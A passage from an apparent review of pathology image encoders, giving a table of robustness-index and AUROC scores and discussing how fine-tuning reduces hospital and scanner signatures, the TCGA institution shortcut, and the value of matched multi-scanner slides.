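|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.649 | 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 0.660 | 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
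| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 0.661 | 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

The index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, and the AUROC rose for every encoder. The gains in the index are slightly overstated because the SPECTRA study used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. The CPTAC results do not have this problem. The best stopping point always came within the first 200 training steps, so the change took very little computing compared with pre-training.

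On a set of tiles from TCGA, however, classification scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. Each TCGA institution code corresponds to one type of cancer, so an encoder that recognises the institution can use it to help identify the cancer. Scores may have fallen because the encoders lost this shortcut or because they lost useful information about the tissue, and it is impossible to tell which from this study. Predicted probabilities also became less accurate for four of the seven encoders.

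Filiot and colleagues report similar gains with their own method. Fine-tuning raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. For Phikon-v2, the embeddings of the five Camelyon hospitals mixed together, even though the fine-tuning used no data from those hospitals. Scores on slide-level tasks rose for all ten encoders, from an average of 54.9 to 56.6. The 43% improvement in performance given in the abstract refers to the encoders' positions in three rankings, so it makes the gain look much larger than it is. The SPECTRA study notes that Filiot and colleagues had not published their training data or objective as of September 2026, which prevents others from checking the method.

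Both studies suggest that developers can remove much of the signature with little loss of accuracy, and often with a small gain. They provide less evidence about using a finished model at a new hospital, because the gains appear to come mainly from heads trained and tested on the same collections.

The PLISM dataset comes from one institution, yet fine-tuning on it made encoders less sensitive to differences between hospitals elsewhere. In data pooled from several hospitals, each patient's tissue normally comes from only one laboratory, so the effect of the scanner can't be separated from differences between patients. Matched scans show the same tissue with only the preparation or the scanner changed. To reduce a model's sensitivity to these technical differences, a hospital may therefore gain more from scanning some of its own slides on several machines than from adding another hospital's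 archive. It would still need partners to supply data on rare cancers and patients it never sees.
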